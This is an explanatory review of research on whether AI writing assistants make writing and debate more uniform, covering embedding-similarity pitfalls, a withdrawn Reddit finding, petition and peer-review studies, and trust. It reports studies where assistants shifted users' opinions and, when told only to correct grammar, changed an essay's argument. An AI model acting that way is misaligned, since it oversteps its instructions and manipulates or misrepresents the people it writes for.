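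Sourati and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Utami and Sasano all found that formal English was becoming more uniform before ChatGPT existed. Translation software, coaching and shared professional norms were apparently contributing to this trend. Simply comparing averages from before and after November 2022 would therefore mean attributing all of the change to ChatGPT.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

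A better test would compare people who lost access to ChatGPT with people who kept it. This became possible in 2023, when a dispute with Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used the ban to study how AI affects the number of reviews customers post.

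The same design could test for homogenisation. If Italian reviews became less alike during the ban and more alike again afterwards, while reviews in Spain and France did not, ChatGPT would be the likely cause. A worldwide trend would have affected all three countries, and few other influences would have stopped and resumed on those dates. But Gu and Spann measured the volume of reviews, so their study doesn't show whether the wording or content changed.

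Even a good study of similarity might have found no effect from Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, and people could get around it with software that hid their location. If Italians had been using ChatGPT to polish 5% of their reviews, and polishing reduced variance by about a fifth, stopping all of that use would have raised the variance by only about 1%. The ban was also too short to reveal much about imitation, because people who had picked up ChatGPT's writing habits by reading its text would have kept them for those four weeks.

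## A withdrawn Reddit finding and the measurement of similarity

Researchers mostly use the cosine similarity of embeddings to test whether texts have converged in meaning. That score can change for reasons unrelated to meaning, and in 2026 a researcher withdrew a striking result after finding one such reason.

In August, Fengming Liu (2026) reported in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology* that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Liu withdrew the claim in November after remeasuring all 6,056,593 comments. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) explain the error and check for it elsewhere.

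### The August finding

The comments came from r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, two political question-and-answer communities, and covered January 2019 to December 2025. Users label their politics with a tag beside their names, so Liu could sort them into left and right. For each month, Liu calculated the average similarity between comments by people on the same side in the same community. The similarity scores were based on embeddings from DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft language model that had not been trained to judge whether texts are alike.

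Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives had been growing less alike since 2019. When ChatGPT was released, their average similarity jumped 0.0081 above a straight line fitted to the earlier months, or about 0.8 standard deviations of the monthly figures. Left-wing users there showed no clear jump. But the conservatives' average similarity was still slightly lower after the release (0.923) than before it (0.929). The claim therefore depended on the earlier decline being real and on assuming it would have continued.

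Liu checked the result with several statistical methods, and most of them supported it. But when Liu repeated the test with 2,377 different dates in place of ChatGPT's release, about half produced a larger jump. The jump also disappeared when Liu let the trend line curve freely, and when Liu included only people who had posted both before and after the release. Liu concluded that the range of acceptable arguments in the community had narrowed gradually, without individual members changing how they wrote.

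A simpler explanation was that the similarity scores were flawed. Adding more statistical methods couldn't reveal this, because every method used the same scores.

### Why longer comments looked more alike

Measured with DeBERTa, two randomly chosen Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92, although many such pairs have little in common. Specialists already knew the cause. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that language models' word embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so they point in roughly the same direction. In the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words were, on average, almost perfectly similar.

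Longer texts crowd together even more, and a simplified calculation shows why. DeBERTa produces an embedding for each word or part of a word, and Liu averaged these to get one embedding per comment. Suppose every word's embedding is the sum of a part that all words share and a part of its own. Both parts have length 1, and the word's own part points in a random direction. Averaging leaves the shared part intact, while the words' own parts partly cancel out. For two unrelated comments of n words each:

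similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + 1/n)

This gives 0.909 for 10-word comments and 0.993 for 150-word comments, even though the comments have nothing in common in either case.

Liu and Shu tested the effect on 20,000 real comments of at least 150 words. The average similarity was 0.904 when they kept only the first 10 words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. This difference of 0.064 was eight times the jump reported in August, even though the commenters and discussions were the same at both lengths. The difference was smaller than in the simplified calculation, probably because the words in a comment share a subject and so cancel out less completely.

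Length may not be the underlying cause. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reported that the embeddings of longer texts collapse into a narrow space. But *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that variety within a text predicts this crowding better than length does. The embedding of a text that moves between several subjects is closer to the overall average than that of an equally long text on one subject. The truncation test can't separate the two explanations, since 150 words usually contain more variety than the first 10. Under either explanation, the similarity score can rise even if people's writing has not become more alike.

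Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed at about that length. As the comments got shorter, their similarity scores fell, which made them look more varied. When the comments stopped shrinking, the scores stopped falling. But the straight line fitted to the earlier months kept going down, so the flat scores after 2022 looked like a rise.

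### How much of the finding length explains

To find out how much of the effect came from length, Liu and Shu created a placebo version of the data. They replaced each comment in a sample of 915,225 with a random comment of about the same length from either side and any month. This kept each group's monthly mix of lengths but removed any real change in what conservatives or progressives wrote.

In the real sample, the conservatives' shift exceeded the progressives' by 0.0089. In the placebo data the difference averaged 0.0072, so length alone reproduced 81% of the effect. Liu and Shu repeated the replacement 50 times, and 58% of the runs gave a statistically significant result.

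Short comments from 2019 may differ from short comments from 2024 in other ways, so Liu and Shu also ran a stricter simulation. They drew every comment from a single pool of 8,000 long ones and cut them to match the lengths seen in each group and month. This reproduced 78% of the effect. In other simulations, where comment length never changed, the statistical test still found an effect 10% to 15% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. A barely significant result from this kind of test would therefore be weak evidence even with a sound measure.

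The corrected measure compares comments only with others of similar length. It sorts them into five length bands, calculates the average similarity within each band, and averages the five results. With DeBERTa, this cut the difference between the two sides' shifts from 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly scores to 1.09, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). When Liu and Shu also compared the two sides' shifts using all six million comments and mpnet, a model trained to recognise similar sentences, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations.

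### The camps converged before ChatGPT

The new measurements did show a large change, but it was between the two sides and came before ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu calculated the squared distance between the average left-wing and average right-wing embeddings, again within length bands. This distance fell by 88% in r/AskConservatives, from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, and by 69% in r/AskALiberal. After ChatGPT's release, it stayed flat in r/AskConservatives and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal.

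A classifier gave a similar result. Given one left-wing and one right-wing comment from r/AskConservatives, it would have correctly identified which was which about 69% of the time in 2019 but only 57% by 2022. Comment length can't explain much of this, because a classifier that used only length did barely better than chance.

A simple before-and-after comparison could have led researchers to attribute this convergence to ChatGPT. Liu and Shu don't know what caused it. The communities' membership was changing, and the data are too noisy to show how much of the convergence came from established members and how much from newcomers. Some of the earlier fall in similarity among conservatives remained after the length correction, and changes in who was posting explain most of that remainder. In the early years, a few prolific commenters and busy discussions supplied a large share of the comments.

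Liu and Shu also examined 192,975 direct replies. Replies resembled the comments they answered more closely when those comments came from the other side than when they came from the replier's own side. People also quoted the other side more often, which accounts for part of the difference. This resemblance did not increase after ChatGPT's release.

### The same false signal on Stack Exchange

Liu and Shu repeated the analysis on 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose four technical sites and four on English, history, philosophy and travel, and used data from January 2018 to March 2024.

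On the two largest technical sites, the DeBERTa scores seemed to show strong homogenisation after ChatGPT's release:

| Site | Average answer before and after | Apparent rise in similarity | Rise in the placebo data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super User | 103 and 109 words | 1.62 standard deviations | 1.90 |
| Unix & Linux | 95 and 110 words | 1.63 standard deviations | 2.09 |

Length explains the whole rise on both technical sites. Once Liu and Shu corrected for it, they found no homogenisation with any of the three embedding models they tried. The false signal came from answers getting longer, whereas on Reddit it had come from comments that got shorter and then stopped shrinking.

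ChatGPT may have caused some of the extra length, since people who use an assistant might post longer answers. That would be a real change in how people write, but it would not mean their answers had become more alike.

The effect of length on the scores varies by model and site, so researchers can't assume that longer texts score higher. On Reddit, scores from BGE, another model trained for sentence similarity, rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as comments grew from 10 to 150 words, while mpnet's stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. On Stack Exchange, BGE's scores hardly changed with length, and mpnet's fell as answers grew to about 40 words.

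### A shared news agenda

Comments of equal length can also become more alike because people are discussing the same event. To measure this effect, Liu and Shu chose 30 American political events in advance, including elections and the first impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump, and tracked the weekly similarity between comments in different discussions.

Similarity rose by 1.3 to 2.1 times its typical weekly fluctuation in the week of an event and the week after. The rise had disappeared by the sixth week. None of 500 random selections of ordinary weeks produced an effect that large.

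Liu and Shu then tried to separate similarity in topic from similarity in style. They found the main direction in which each week's embeddings varied and used it as a rough indicator of the dominant topic. Similarity along that direction rose sharply after an event, but the similarity that remained after removing it did not. Comments within the same discussion did not become more alike either. People were apparently discussing the same news, but not in a more similar way.

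The largest spike in r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and the next largest came in the summer and autumn of 2024, during the American presidential campaign. All of these spikes came after ChatGPT's release, so anyone who simply compared earlier and later years could mistake a busy news period for an effect of AI. The method for separating topic from voice is crude, since one direction can't capture everything about a week's news. Liu and Shu present it as a demonstration of the problem rather than a solution.

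### Which other studies are at risk

Liu and Shu found 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogenisation or diversity, and rated how exposed each was to the length problem. Of the 12 that compared different periods, they rated 6 at medium risk or higher. Of the other 19, they rated only 4 that high, and 3 of those used models that, like DeBERTa, had not been trained to judge similarity. The ratings are their own judgement of where length could have distorted a result, and do not establish that it did.

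The application-essay research by Moon and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem because it compares different admissions years. This weakens its evidence that applicants' essays have grown closer in meaning, although the team's controlled experiments don't depend on a comparison over time. The problem doesn't affect the word counts or the estimates of how much text is AI-written, because they don't use this similarity measure.

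*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) has a much stronger design than most comparisons over time. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI drafting tool eleven weeks before users in Australia, so the researchers could compare countries with and without the tool during the same weeks. They estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions where the tool was available. Access raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23%.

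The comparison with Australia suggests that the tool very probably caused the rise in the similarity score. But the tool also made the median petition 49% longer, and the comparison can't show how much of the rise came from length. Some real convergence seems likely when one model with one built-in prompt writes half of the petitions. A placebo test that changed only length would give a better estimate of how much convergence there was.

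Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For varied everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers treated each list of uses as a single text, so the lists could appear to converge if newer models wrote longer ones. The researchers leave checks on length to future work.

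A high rating doesn't necessarily affect a study's main result. Liu and Shu also include *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), but its central finding is that unverified reviews on Trustpilot became more negative after OpenAI released new models. That finding is based on star ratings, which the length of a review can't distort in this way.

### The story experiment survives, but a common correction reverses it

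Liu and Shu also re-analysed the 293 stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which some writers received story ideas from GPT-4. Because writers were randomly assigned, changes over time should not distort the comparison. The original analysis found that stories by people who received one AI idea were 0.56 standard deviations more alike. Using the same measure with three other models, Liu and Shu found an effect of 0.29 to 0.50. The AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer. After adjustment for length, the effect with DeBERTa was 0.21, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

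They then tried a common remedy for embeddings that all point in roughly the same direction. They subtracted the average embedding of all the texts from each text's embedding, then rescaled the result to a length of 1. This reversed the finding under all three models, so the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the others.

For example, suppose AI-assisted stories make up most of the collection, so the overall average lies among them. Measured from that average, two of them are at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and two unaided stories are at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The AI-assisted stories are only 0.2 apart, compared with 1 for the unaided ones. But they lie on opposite sides of the average, so after the correction and rescaling their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible score, while the unaided stories score 0.6.

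Liu and Shu avoided this by measuring each story's squared distance from the centre of its own group, without rescaling. The AI-assisted stories were again more alike, by 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. Their re-analysis supports Doshi and Hauser's finding and gives other researchers a reason to test a correction on data with a known effect before relying on it.

### A procedure for measuring similarity

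Liu and Shu recommend the following steps for studies that use embeddings to measure homogenisation:

1. Report the average similarity of random pairs of texts, and how much of the score comes from the direction that all the embeddings share. In the Reddit data, one direction supplied 99.9% of the DeBERTa score, which left almost no room for differences in meaning to register.
2. Use a model trained to recognise similar sentences. This helps but isn't enough, as BGE's results on Reddit showed.
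3. Control for length, for example by comparing texts only within the same length band.
4. Avoid subtracting the average and then rescaling. Measure distances from each group's centre instead, and investigate if the two approaches give opposite results.
5. Replace every text with a random one of the same length, repeat the analysis, and publish the result beside the main estimate. This requires no new embeddings.
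6. Check how much of the change a shared topic can explain, and test the effect of major news events directly.
7. Repeat the analysis with several models and several starting dates.
8. Run it on artificial data with no real effect to see how often it gives a false alarm.

Some of this advice predates Liu's August paper. In May, *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) recommended reporting text lengths alongside similarity scores, comparing texts of matched length and checking results with more than one measure.

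Step 5 is probably the most useful for readers, because it gives one number for how much of a reported trend could be due to length. It can't detect other problems, such as a change in topics or membership, so the remaining steps are still needed.

### What two political forums cannot settle

The corrected result removes the evidence that conservatives were more susceptible to homogenisation than progressives. It has much less bearing on whether AI assistants are making public writing more alike in general.

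Political discussion communities are among the hardest places to find an effect. La Cava and colleagues cautiously estimated that AI text never exceeded 1.3% of monthly comments in Reddit's politics community. At that level, only about one in 6,000 random pairs of comments would both be AI-written. Even if the two comments in each of those pairs were nearly identical, they would hardly change the average similarity. LinkedIn posts could have become much more uniform over the same period.

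The result also depends on the starting date. Fitting the earlier trend to data from 2021 onwards leaves out the years in which the conservatives' comments got shorter the fastest. With that baseline and the correction for length, all four groups (left and right in each community) became more alike than their trends predicted, by 2.1 to 3.2 standard deviations of the 2021–22 monthly figures. This doesn't support the original claim, because the conservatives in r/AskConservatives shifted the least, but everybody in these communities may have converged somewhat after 2022.

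Those shifts may not mean much, because the 2021 baseline has only 23 months before ChatGPT's release and its trend has to predict the following 37. News events could also have contributed. Left and right in the same community tended to rise and fall together from month to month, while the two communities followed each other only weakly. This suggests that the monthly movements had more to do with local causes, such as changes in moderation, than with anything the communities shared.

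Finally, style may have converged even if meaning did not. Models such as mpnet are trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning, so they may not detect shared habits of punctuation or phrasing.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found such a split in computer code. Burtch compared 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in their literal wording, but embeddings designed to capture their purpose and approach showed no significant change. This was the only study over time in Liu and Shu's survey that subtracted the average embedding, though they found no sign that it adjusted for length.

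Programmers often set a seed, an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce their results, and these choices are easy to count without embeddings. By May 2026, 91.9% of the Kaggle programs that set a seed used 42, a number made famous by a Douglas Adams novel. It was already popular before ChatGPT, but its share grew about four times as fast afterwards. Variable names and routines for loading data also converged, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch suggests that people tell an assistant which method they want and let it decide the rest. If people on a political forum gave an assistant their opinions and let it choose the words, their wording could converge while their opinions did not, and a measure of meaning would barely register the change.

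## Evidence on debate itself: positions, identity and trust

Communities that write alike can still disagree as strongly as before, so evidence about style can't establish the last step of the argument, that discussion becomes less diverse. Researchers have tested that step more directly by studying the positions people take with an assistant's help, what readers infer about a writer, and how much readers trust a text.

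### Neutral essays and stronger opinions

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly selected 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which they could use in any way they liked, and 27 of those had it generate roughly 40% or more of their text. The researchers then used GPT-4o to label each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 heavy users than among the 45 people who wrote without AI. For example, if 30% of the people writing without AI had stayed neutral, about 51% of the heavy users would have.

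The researchers assigned access to the assistant at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let the assistant write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The 28 lighter users wrote essays similar to those of people who worked alone, which could be because heavy use makes essays more neutral or because people with weaker opinions choose to use the assistant heavily. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, although the lighter users would dilute any effect. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

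A much larger study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found nearly the opposite. In it, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory, from 0 to 100. They then listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote a second paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the finished text, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident than their own paragraphs did.

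The two studies may have found different effects because the models were given different information. Röttger and colleagues' participants always told the model what they thought, so it had a position to argue for. Someone writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without stating a view, and the model may well then survey both sides. If this explanation is right, both effects could occur in the same forum. Undecided members would post balanced summaries, decided members would post more forceful versions of their views, and hesitant posts that lean one way would become rarer.

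The writers in the British study changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and usually slightly. This is some of the most direct evidence on how readily people accept an assistant's text unchanged, although the writers weren't publishing it. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

### Whether rewriting changes what people say

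Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether these effects also occur when a person has already written a draft. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar. The models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings in much the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars, while the students' revisions moved them a shorter distance and in various directions.

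One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct the grammar, it dropped "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The comparison now favours the cars, but the sentence still concludes that America isn't ready for them.

Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their rewriting experiment that assistants preserve content. But the 20 pairs of texts they checked by hand all came from Reddit stories, which seldom argue for a position, and the risk is greater in opinion essays, where changing a single clause can reverse the argument.

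The two teams also made different comparisons. Sourati and colleagues measured how close each rewrite was to its original, while Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' changes with the ones students made themselves. Each rewrite can stay close to its original even if many small changes all favour the same side. Embeddings can also miss a reversal like the one involving "perks" and "cons".

A weakness of the grammar test is that the expert's comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix the grammar was also given suggestions for changing the argument. The comments are unlikely to fully explain the changes, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without them. To settle the question, people would have to read many opinion texts before and after editing and count how often a claim had changed.

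As with the five communities, essays become more alike only if those furthest from the assistant's usual output move the most, not if all move the same distance in one direction. Röttger and colleagues found this pattern in readers' impressions. Writers who seemed unusually hesitant in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence from AI, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a drop of about 28% in variance. Readers' impressions also became significantly more uniform on most of the 29 qualities they rated.

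To look for effects on real decisions, Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They compared about 9,000 AI-written reviews with human reviews of the same papers. The conference forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but Pangram's detector classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The paper's abstract gives the gap as a full point, which doesn't match these averages. The AI reviews were more than twice as likely as the human ones to comment on whether others could reproduce the research. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list unclear writing as a weakness and 32% more likely to discuss the work's relevance.

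Each pair of reviews concerned the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these results. Differences between reviewers still might. For example, someone who breaks the rule on AI may also be a less careful judge.

The shared criteria matter more for homogenisation than the higher scores do, because a conference asks several people to review a paper so that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose three reviewers' scores each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r. Then:

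variance of the average score's error = (1 + 2r) / 3

If the errors in three reviews are independent, averaging the reviews cuts the error variance to 1/3 of a single review's. If the correlation between the errors, r, is 0.5, the variance falls only to 2/3, so the three reviews are as informative as one and a half independent ones. Reviewers who all relied on one model could reach that correlation without discussing the paper, although the comparison of AI and human reviews doesn't measure r.

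### Assistants that favour one side

An assistant can also narrow debate by changing its users' minds. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, built on an early language model, that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

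*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea again in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the final version in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people with criminal convictions among the topics. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that its suggestions were biased.

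Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings before or after the writing task did not prevent the shift in attitudes. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments for the same position did. One proposed reason is that people who accept a suggestion have in effect written the argument themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar process. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could choose only from those an opinionated assistant showed them. They then adapted these ideas to their own experiences and tone. A writer can therefore feel fully in control while considering a narrower range of arguments.

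The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so an ordinary one probably has a weaker effect. The effect on public opinion also depends on whether different assistants favour the same side. If half pushed users one way and half the other, individuals would change their minds but public opinion might not narrow. *IssueBench* (2025) tests for such leanings with 2.49 million prompts, combining 3,916 templates for writing requests with 212 political issues in three framings each. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models leaned the same way. Models from three companies also moved the self-driving car essays in the same direction when revising them, which suggests a shared lean.

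### Who the writer seems to be

People judge an argument partly by who seems to be making it. In a second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting hides writers' characteristics. They trained classifiers to guess the age, gender and party of 710 members of the US Congress from their speeches. They trained others to guess personality, empathy and moral values from student essays, reactions to news articles and Facebook posts by people who had completed psychological questionnaires. They then applied the classifiers to versions of these texts produced by the three models from their rewriting experiment.

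The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most members of a group and rarely mislabels anyone else. The score fell by about 0.06 on average, or 6 points out of 100. That sounds small, but several of the classifiers had been only slightly better than guessing to begin with:

| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
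|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Rewriting removed between a third and a half of the usable signal for most traits, and nearly all of it for age. These losses may overstate how much information disappears from the text itself, because a classifier trained on rewritten texts might detect cues that one trained on the originals misses.

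The errors were also skewed, with the classifiers more often labelling authors as older, as male and as Democrats after rewriting. Sourati and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards an older, male and politically liberal voice. All the evidence for this profile comes from congressional speeches dating back to the 1870s, when the party labels meant something different. Members of Congress are also an unusual group for studying how younger people write.

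Human readers formed a similar impression of Röttger and colleagues' writers. When AI had written the paragraph, the odds that readers placed its author in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high, and the odds that they thought the author was a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. They also guessed higher incomes and were slightly more likely to think the author was White. These readers were judging ordinary British adults who were writing about current issues, so their guesses are better evidence about public debate than the congressional data.

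In a third study, Sourati and colleagues checked individual cues. In the original student essays, people who scored high on openness used more long words, but this link was no longer significant after rewriting. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words remained intact. Some of the reported losses are minor. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns lost statistical significance after falling only from 0.064 to 0.055.

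Losing these cues can protect people. Employers, governments and advertisers will find it harder to infer someone's politics or mental health from posts that an assistant has rewritten. But Sourati and colleagues point out in their opinion article that doctors may also lose useful cues. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease often begin to repeat themselves and leave out small grammatical words, and an assistant that tidies up their messages would remove these early signs.

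### An AI tool on a petition site

Most of these experiments used paid participants. The staggered launch of Change.org's AI drafting tool better shows what happens when people care about the outcome. Corpus and colleagues found that petitions became harder to read by about one and a half American school grades, as well as longer and more similar, as described earlier. In petition titles, "implement" and "establish" replaced short verbs such as "stop" and "let".

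Independent raters judged petitions from the period when the tool was available to be better written and more persuasive, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure. But these petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3), and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve either.

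Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations. The tool may have improved the wording without adding the local knowledge that makes a cause convincing, and petition titles did become less specific. Readers may have suspected that petitions were written with AI, though the site gave them no sign of it at the time. Or petitioners may have felt less attached to a text they hadn't written and done less to share it. A fourth possibility is that petitions compete for limited attention, so if they all improve at once, none gains an advantage and the overall success rate stays the same.

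Well-written petitions were more likely to succeed before the AI writing tool was introduced, but afterwards this relationship weakened or even reversed. Readers may once have taken good prose as a sign that a petitioner had worked hard on a cause, which they can't do when anybody can produce it from a short description. If so, homogenisation has a drawback even when every text gets better, because readers lose a way of telling texts apart.

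The researchers also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between petitions, the share that received a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But the share also fell among people who had the tool both times, so this is weak evidence that the tool did any harm.

### Trust, suspicion and false accusations

Readers who don't know that AI shaped a text trust it at least as much as human writing. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models revise six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three revised posts. The revisions had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent the posts seemed. Participants then judged whether a person had written each post without AI, and were right 49% of the time.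 The instruction that raised the ratings most also told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post.

Röttger and colleagues tested trust with real money. In each round, a reader received 20 pence and could pass some of it to a paragraph's writer, who would get triple that amount and could send some back. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when AI had written the paragraph. In a separate test with 7,996 people, AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than human ones did on a 100-point scale. Both advantages were largest for the AI paragraphs that had most changed how the writer came across. AI paragraphs that had changed that impression only a little were no more persuasive than the writers' own.

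Believing that a text is AI-written can lower readers' trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. Joos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when their profiles were labelled as written with an AI assistant, although people had written the profiles themselves. But a larger experiment in 2024 found that labels did not significantly change how credible people considered texts.

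If the penalty depends on whether readers believe a text is AI-generated, and they are poor at recognising AI text, much of the penalty will fall on people who wrote every word themselves. In Pangram's data, 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words were fully AI-generated. If readers suspected these posts at random, 97% of the posts they suspected would not be fully AI-generated. Even readers who spotted 80% of the AI posts and wrongly suspected only 10% of the others would be wrong about four in five of the posts they suspected.

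Some groups seem to face more of these accusations. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to report this. The paper also cites evidence that AI detectors are more likely to flag text by non-native English speakers.

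Members of volunteer-run sites often have to judge for themselves whether text is AI-written. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) catalogues the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for suspecting AI. Some can be checked against a user's record, such as an abrupt change in writing style or a habit of adding text in massive chunks. Others are circular, such as calling the text "AI slop" or its origin "obvious". *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) found that most survey respondents believed they could tell AI text from human text, but that interviewees often struggled to do so.

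Despite suspicion of AI writing, it is associated with more engagement on LinkedIn. Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author and found that each rise of 0.1 in a detector's AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Most of the difference was associated with longer posts and fewer links. Reactions are a poor measure of trust, but authors who see them increase have a reason to keep using an assistant. Little of this writing concerns political debate. The heaviest AI users wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, and the lightest in 5.9%.

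### Who gains from a common standard

In their opinion article, Sourati and colleagues warn that groups reason worse when their members think alike. They argue that assistants present the norms of privileged groups as the standard of clarity and intelligence, which creates "an illusion of consensus" and suppresses other ways of seeing a problem. The experiments support parts of this argument. Assistants can lean the same way politically, shift their users' opinions and make writers sound more privileged. But they can also make people on opposing sides sound further apart, and measurements of individual texts don't show how well a group reasons.

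There is also a good case for a common standard, since an assistant gives second-language and less practised writers a cheap way around prejudice against awkward grammar or an unfamiliar dialect. In the British study, those whose own paragraphs made the weakest impression gained the most from AI. On LinkedIn, average AI scores were higher in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States or Britain, which is what one would expect if second-language writers found assistants especially useful. (The detector may also make more mistakes on their writing.)

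The results from the petition site are disappointing for this case. The number of people who started petitions did not rise when the tool arrived, and people whose first petition had failed did no better on their second if they had access to AI. However, the site was already easy to use, and its tool produced a draft from a short description rather than helping people express an argument they had already worked out.

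People on both sides can cite the finding that readers took AI-assisted writers for educated native speakers. An immigrant's view on housing may get a fairer hearing, but readers may not realise that an immigrant holds it, so the debate sounds less diverse than it is. The writer's advantage may not last, because once everyone sounds educated, employers and other readers will look for different signs of ability.

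Ideally, an assistant would fix what makes a text hard to follow and leave the writer's position and personality alone. Röttger and colleagues found this hard to achieve. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme did not lead them to edit more, and a short instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. Generating several drafts and automatically choosing the one whose position seemed closest to the writer's own cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but those drafts also sounded less clear and confident. Writers still preferred the AI version to their own in 48.8% of cases, but this was down from 58.9%, so companies that compete for users have little reason to offer such an assistant.
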